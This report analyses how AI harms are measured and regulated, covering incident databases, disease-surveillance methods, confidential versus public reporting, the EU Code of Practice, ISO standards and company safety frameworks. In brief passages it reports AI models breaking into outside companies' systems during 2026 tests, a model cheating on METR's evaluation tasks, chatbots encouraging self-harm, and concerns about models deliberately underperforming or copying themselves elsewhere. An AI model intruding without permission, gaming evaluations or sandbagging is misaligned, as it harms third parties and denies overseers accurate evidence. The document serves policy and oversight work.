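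Comparing one product with itself over time avoids some of these problems. If people report a quarter of A's incidents every year, a doubling in reports per session means the risk has doubled, even if nobody knows the share. But the share may change. If a well-publicized lawsuit prompts people to report half of A's incidents instead of a quarter, reports per session will double even though the product is no more dangerous.

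Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the number of missing cases by comparing two lists. Suppose a hospital's complaints office records 60 harmful answers from a chatbot, an independent survey of patients finds 40, and 12 are on both lists. The survey caught 12 of the office's 60 cases, or a fifth. If it also caught a fifth of all cases, its 40 cases imply a total of about 200. This works only if being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. The two public AI databases probably draw on many of the same news stories, so comparing them would underestimate the number of missing cases.

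### Driverless cars, where the mileage is known

California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. An analyst can therefore calculate collisions per million miles without relying on press reports. Mileage is an imperfect measure because a mile in a crowded city is riskier than one on an empty road, but nothing comparable exists for chatbots.

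Abraham and colleagues used these records to check the AI Incident Database, comparing its monthly count of driverless-car incidents with the official count of collisions from 2019 to early 2025. The database listed between zero and four incidents a month, while the official count reached 22. The two counts were barely correlated, at 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Allowing for delays in press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20.

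The researchers also used each series to classify every month into a phase, such as rapid growth or a steady level of harm. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The press-based data did not show several changes in the official record, including one in 2023 that probably reflects the driverless-car company Cruise suspending operations.

The comparison is a little unfair, because journalists write about serious crashes, whereas the official count gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a death. A database of press reports might track severe harm better than it tracks collisions. Still, using this one to judge whether collisions were rising or falling would have been little better than guessing.

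Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of press-reported incidents was nearly flat while the cars drove more, so the rate per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that wider deployment, rather than rising risk, accounts for the incidents. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no change in risk.

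### Borrowing from disease surveillance

Public health agencies face a similar problem with infections, because many sick people never see a doctor and testing varies from place to place. Two of the 2026 papers adapt the agencies' methods to AI.

Mengesha and colleagues start with a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate exposure and harm separately for two periods and compare the trends. If direct measurements don't exist, they combine partial sources or ask experts. They give no answer if the plausible range is too wide.

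Their main example is American users who discuss suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. From OpenAI's figures, web traffic and user numbers, they estimate that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses therefore rose by two thirds, while their share of conversations fell from 60% to 33%. From the count alone, a reader would probably have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to each user, and would have missed the growth in total harm by looking only at the share.

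These figures depend on large assumptions. OpenAI measured the proportion of users with signs of suicidal planning in October 2025, and the researchers applied it to both years and to every company's chatbot, so the estimated rise in exposure reflects only the growth in users. The failure rates come from test conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, which means the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high.

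The researchers tried to allow for uncertainty by letting each estimate vary, usually by a factor of 1.5 or 2. In 58.6% of their simulations, exposure rose and the rate of harm fell. Both rose in 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% gave no clear result. These percentages aren't precise probabilities, because the factors were themselves rough guesses.

The method works least well for deliberate misuse, because criminals don't publish how many attacks they attempt and victims rarely report failed ones. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

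Abraham and colleagues did try to analyze deepfake incidents, using a different method. They sort each type of incident into one of six phases, from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. The suggested response differs by phase, much as a health agency treats a new outbreak differently from seasonal flu. Before choosing a phase, they correct the counts for late reports, public attention and exposure.

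For deepfakes, the researchers measured attention with Google searches and exposure with the number of "stars" software developers had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub. The corrected data show a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. This result held when they varied their settings, but it depends on whether stars reflect use. People can star a tool without ever running it, and a criminal may use a commercial app that isn't on GitHub.

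After the poor match for driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues concluded that no formula should assign the phase by itself. They want experts to decide, using the corrected data and their knowledge of the industry. This is sensible, but the result then depends on who is on the panel, and nobody has yet tested whether two panels would agree.

### Confidential reports or public ones

The usual argument for confidential reporting comes from aviation. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of errors and near misses from American pilots, controllers and others. It removes names before publishing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation. These protections give people who would otherwise stay silent a reason to come forward. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting AI near misses, although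 mature high-risk industries routinely collect such reports.

AI developers have similar reasons not to report incidents. A report may expose them to lawsuits, help competitors or reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it. In the EU, authorities also have seven days after a report to take appropriate measures, which can include recalling the product, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Companies will therefore be tempted to interpret "serious" narrowly and report fewer incidents.

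Confidentiality would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. Hundreds of thousands of people hold an American pilot's licence, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so readers could often guess which one an anonymous report described. Blame also has a different role, because a pilot who makes an honest mistake risks dying in a crash, whereas an AI company may profit from a product that harms others.

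The intrusions of 2026 are the best evidence for public disclosure. OpenAI's published account led to the discovery of several other intrusions, which a confidential report to a regulator might not have done. Public accounts also let outsiders challenge a company's explanation, as critics did when they blamed poor security.

Reports can be kept confidential in some cases or at some stages and made public in others. Confidentiality makes most sense for near misses and for weaknesses that attackers could still exploit. It is hard to justify when an incident harmed people outside the company and the company has since fixed the fault. Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who favour compulsory reporting of both incidents and near misses, along with voluntary reports from the public.

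California keeps individual incident reports confidential. Officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so the reports can still reach people with the power to act. Researchers and rival developers will see only the annual summary. If that summary gave the number of users or sessions each group of incidents came from, researchers could calculate a rate of reported incidents without learning any company's secrets.

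### Whether reports lead to new tests

Rao and colleagues argue that incident monitoring should feed back into testing before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance after learning of these problems in ChatGPT, and Anthropic built a simulated version of its security incidents. In both cases, the developer could reconstruct what had happened from conversations or test records it already had, and neither test came from a report to a regulator.

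An incident report that meets the legal requirements may not contain enough detail to build a test from. The text of SB 53 on CounselStack, a legal research site, requires four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A company could comply without providing the prompts, the model version or the tools the model had. Another developer would learn what kind of failure had occurred but could not reproduce it.

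Article 73 is more useful in this respect. The company has to investigate the incident and assess the risk. While investigating, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes without first telling the authorities. With a chatbot, this would mean keeping the old version, its instructions and the relevant conversations. That can conflict with privacy, and a hospital may not have access to everything its supplier's model received.

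Even complete records need interpretation. Sidhu and colleagues describe a method for analysing incidents involving AI agents. It separates faults in the system, such as its training, from the circumstances and from errors of reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, the open internet connection was a circumstance, and the assumption that the company had agreed to take part was an error of reasoning. Checking the connection would address only the circumstance. To find out whether a later model makes the same error, testers would need a scenario in which the target is plainly real and has not given permission.

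Automatic monitoring would miss some of the cases worth turning into tests. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Many failures that reach a complaints office are ones nobody thought to program a monitor to detect, so the tests probably don't cover them either. A hospital that turned each confirmed complaint into a test question could check every new version of its chatbot for the same fault. It would still need to compare complaints per thousand conversations before and after the change to find out whether passing the test had made patients safer.

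## The European code of practice, and the standards and company frameworks beside it

The most detailed official text on testing AI models is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but few such protocols existed when that duty began in August 2025. The code describes what developers can do in the meantime. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models.

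Three of the experts who led the drafting, Yoshua Bengio, Marta Ziosi and Anka Reuel, also led the *International AI Safety Report*, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and *Evaluation Cards*. They knew how weak many existing tests were. The chapter covers models, not the products other companies build on them, but developers must account for uses they can reasonably foresee.

### One model, from first tests to reassessment

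Suppose a company is training a model that it hopes to release. Under the code, it needs a safety framework that describes how it assesses risks and when it considers them acceptable. During training, it runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as each doubling of the computing power used. It must complete a full assessment before release.

The assessment starts with a list of risks, and every developer must include four: loss of control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer must also consider other risks, including those to public mental health, and decide which of them are systemic. It could decide that a chatbot's tendency to flatter people is not a systemic risk, and the rest of the process would then not cover it.

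For each risk on the list, the company writes scenarios of how harm might come about, gathers outside information such as incident records, and tests the model. Some of the tests must be open-ended, to look for behaviour that nobody expected. The company then estimates the probability and severity of harm, which is more than a capability score provides. But the code accepts estimates in words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", so two companies could use the same words for risks that differ a hundredfold.

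The company decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the model with tiers it has defined itself, much as NIST's Profile lets organisations set their own thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and the company has to add a safety margin for errors in its tests. Suppose it sets a tier at 50% on a set of hacking tasks, and the model scores 41%. If users got its earlier models to score ten points higher than its testers had, the company should treat the new model as having reached the tier and strengthen the safeguards. The code gives no formula for the margin, but it mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is the closest it comes to requiring developers to check how well their past tests predicted what happened.

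By the time of release, the company sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report contains the relevant test results, the reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five examples can show an official what a test looked like, but they are too few to show how often the model failed. If 1% of the outputs were harmful, there would be a 95% chance that all five examples were harmless.

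The code does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. The company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides a shorter one on time and the office accepts that the company is acting in good faith. The company has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

After release, the company monitors the model, for example by collecting user feedback, watching public forums or analysing conversations in a way that protects privacy. If the company runs its own chatbot, it has to monitor the model there too. It doesn't have to do the same for a chatbot that a hospital builds on the model, so it may learn little about the patients who use that chatbot.

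The company must also give independent evaluators free access to the released model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. By contrast, OpenAI could have blocked publication of some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

The company must update its report if something seriously weakens the case that the risks are acceptable, such as an incident, a near miss or evidence that its tests do not reflect real use. If the cause is a planned change to the model, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it also updates the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

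The GPT-4o update of April 2025 came before the code, but a similar update today might not lead to a reassessment. A developer that had left sycophancy off its list of systemic risks could argue that a more flattering model did not affect its case.

### What counts as a rigorous test

Appendix 3 of the code requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts.

| Quality | What it means | Evidence a developer can offer |
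|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as possible under the test conditions | Large enough samples, repeated runs, no test questions in the training data, markers who do not know which group they are marking |
| External validity | The result is a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test | A description of the test environment, its variety and how it differs from real use |
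| Reproducibility | Other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Peer review, independent repetition, or secure release of the data and code to the AI Office |

The eight-week laboratory trial with novices would do well on most aspects of internal validity because of its random assignment and blind marking. It would do worse on statistical power, which the code also mentions. Its external validity is limited because the participants were paid students, not determined attackers. Other researchers could not reproduce the trial exactly once the developers had withdrawn the models.

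The code is least demanding on external validity, because a developer may be able to meet the requirement by describing how the test differs from real use. An honest description helps the reader, but it doesn't show that the test has ever predicted what happens in real use.

For some risks, developers can now gather better evidence by comparing their forecasts with real use, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. The code does not name this method, but it requires evaluations to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. The AI Office could reasonably argue that developers should now make such comparisons for common faults. The comparisons would be of little use for biological attacks, because developers cannot wait for an attack to check a forecast.

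Testers must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant criminals could, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. METR had ten for the Anthropic models it tested in September 2026.

### When a developer needs outside evaluators

Developers normally need independent evaluators as well as their own testers. They can go without independent evaluators if they search early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and find no one qualified. They then have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

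The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one whose risks the developer has found acceptable. The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario or score meaningfully higher on quick benchmarks. The developer must also not know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk.

This exception relies heavily on a kind of test that often misses changes in behaviour. For example, models that researchers trained to sound warmer made more errors, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. The exception is safer for risks that depend mainly on a model's ability, such as hacking, than for risks that depend on how it treats people, such as manipulation.

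The code requires an independent evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but does not specify how much paid work amounts to financial dependence. Accenture, which Anthropic pays for evaluation, is large enough to survive losing one customer, but a small non-profit with the same contract might not be. The AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

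*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the best-known Chinese developers are not on the list. They must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that they do. Signing makes it easier to demonstrate compliance, although following the code is not conclusive proof. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so it probably does not affect many of the smaller signatories.

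### What the Commission can enforce, and what it has done

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

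The European Commission can get far deeper access than outside evaluators usually negotiate. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission request everything the developer's own employees can use, and more if necessary. This can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the ability to change the system's state during a test. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, before opening formal proceedings.

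The unit responsible for evaluation had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also call on a panel of 60 scientists that the Commission appointed in June (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*).

When the Commission appoints an outside expert to test a model, it has to consider any contract the expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. The precaution is sensible, but it may make the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models among the hardest to appoint, because METR and Apollo Research both have recent agreements with developers.

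So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

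The AI Office made its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' intrusions after both companies had voluntarily supplied documents that it considered insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, as saying that the requests concern security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used".

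The formal investigations that Bloomberg reported could be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the intrusions as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption. The code would support that view, because signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's development and to run models in isolated environments that stop them from copying themselves elsewhere. It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a company for breaking a promise in a voluntary code if the Act itself does not cover the conduct.

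### International and European standards

The code allows developers to rely on international standards where they cover the same topics. The main standards require quite different things of testers.

| Standard | What it involves for a tester | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation runs a management system for AI. It decides how to test and monitor its systems, keeps records and audits itself | Published in December 2023. Organisations can obtain certification |
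| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on applying general risk management to AI, from identifying risks to treating and reviewing them | Published in February 2023. Not designed for certification |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Methods for testing AI, based on software testing | An overview of testing came out in 2025. Parts on red teaming and on systems that generate text were still in preparation that year |
| European standards for the AI Act | Ways to meet the rules for high-risk systems, on subjects such as accuracy, robustness and risk management | Originally due in April 2025. A draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025, and the others were less advanced |

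ISO/IEC 42119 is the closest of these to NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks because it deals with how to carry out a test, while ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 are mainly about how an organisation makes decisions. A European standard that the Commission has formally accepted would have more legal weight in the EU than the ISO documents alone, because a company that follows it is presumed to meet the rules it covers.

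Most of the European standards work is for high-risk systems, whose main rules the EU has postponed, partly because the standards were not ready. National enforcement has also been slow. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was.

### Certifying a process and showing that a product is safe

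A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system, not the safety of a particular chatbot's answers. An auditor checks whether the organisation has assessed its risks, assigned responsibility for them, followed its own procedures and corrected problems.

Suppose a certified hospital decides to test each new version of its chatbot on 50 questions and release it if at least 45 answers are safe. The staff run the test, record a score of 46 and review the procedure every year. The auditor might question such a low pass mark, but the standard sets no minimum for chatbots. The hospital could keep its certificate while using a chatbot that gives an unsafe answer to about one question in 12.

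A claim about the product would be more specific, for example that this version misses fewer than one in 100 urgent cases among the hospital's patients. To support that claim with 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 300 urgent cases with no misses. If 2% of messages are urgent, it would have to collect around 15,000 messages and identify the urgent ones. It would have to repeat this after any major change to the model.

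The best argument for certifying processes is that a good procedure for testing, monitoring and withdrawing systems remains useful after a new version makes evidence about the product out of date. But customers can easily read too much into a certificate. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certification, obtained in January 2025, did not guarantee that its models would never break into outside systems, and they did so during tests in 2026.

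The European code combines the two approaches. Much of it concerns procedures and responsibilities, but a developer also has to report results for a particular model and justify releasing it.

### How companies' own frameworks score

Many frontier developers had written safety frameworks before the code required them. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management.

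The researchers used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored 12 companies on each criterion and published supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement with each of the 780 scores. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

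| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling is lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, where companies can borrow least from other industries. The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest for governance. A company could narrow that gap without any advance in measurement, for instance by appointing a senior risk officer who is not also responsible for products, a criterion on which the median score was zero.

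Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. The European code addresses several of these gaps. It requires open-ended testing and measurable risk tiers, and it encourages companies to separate the risk officer's role from product development.

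These scores are judgments about documents, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos also co-wrote the ratings. A different group might weight the criteria differently. The peer ceiling is probably somewhat too high, because taking the best of 12 subjective scores on each criterion favours scores that happened to be generous. Nobody has yet shown that companies with better scores have fewer incidents.

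The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Soon afterwards, in February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of its framework, which dropped the company's promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It also added regular risk reports, some of which METR has since reviewed. One reason Anthropic gave for the new version was that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's score of 34% was for the earlier framework.

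The law may now encourage companies to be vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a violation is hard to show if the company has promised only to "consider" a pause. The European code partly limits this vagueness by requiring developers to justify their criteria to the AI Office and explain each change to their framework.

### Whether rules should wait for better measurement

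A rule based on a bad measurement can do harm. Suppose a law banned the release of any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass at 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, but fail at 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts. A developer whose model passed could advertise it as legally safe. Others would train their models to do well on the official test, making it less informative. Compliance also costs small companies proportionately more. The EU accepted part of this argument when it postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

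Waiting to set rules leaves companies with little reason to pay for measurements that might embarrass them or delay a product. The low scores of the voluntary frameworks suggest that goodwill has not been enough. Rules have also produced useful data before anyone knew exactly how to interpret it. California, for example, requires driverless car companies to report their mileage, while chatbot companies have no equivalent duty.

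Each argument is right about a different kind of rule. A legal pass mark needs a test known to predict harm, and most risks from generative AI have no such test. A duty to keep records, give evaluators access or report incidents needs much less, and it produces evidence that could be used to build better tests. The European code relies mostly on such duties and lets developers set the pass marks, which is reasonable while the tests are so weak.

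The code's main drawback is secrecy. The AI Office will hold developers' pre-release assessments, their updates and their incident reports, often for the same model. It could compare these to learn which tests had predicted real problems, but the code does not require it to do so or to publish the results.
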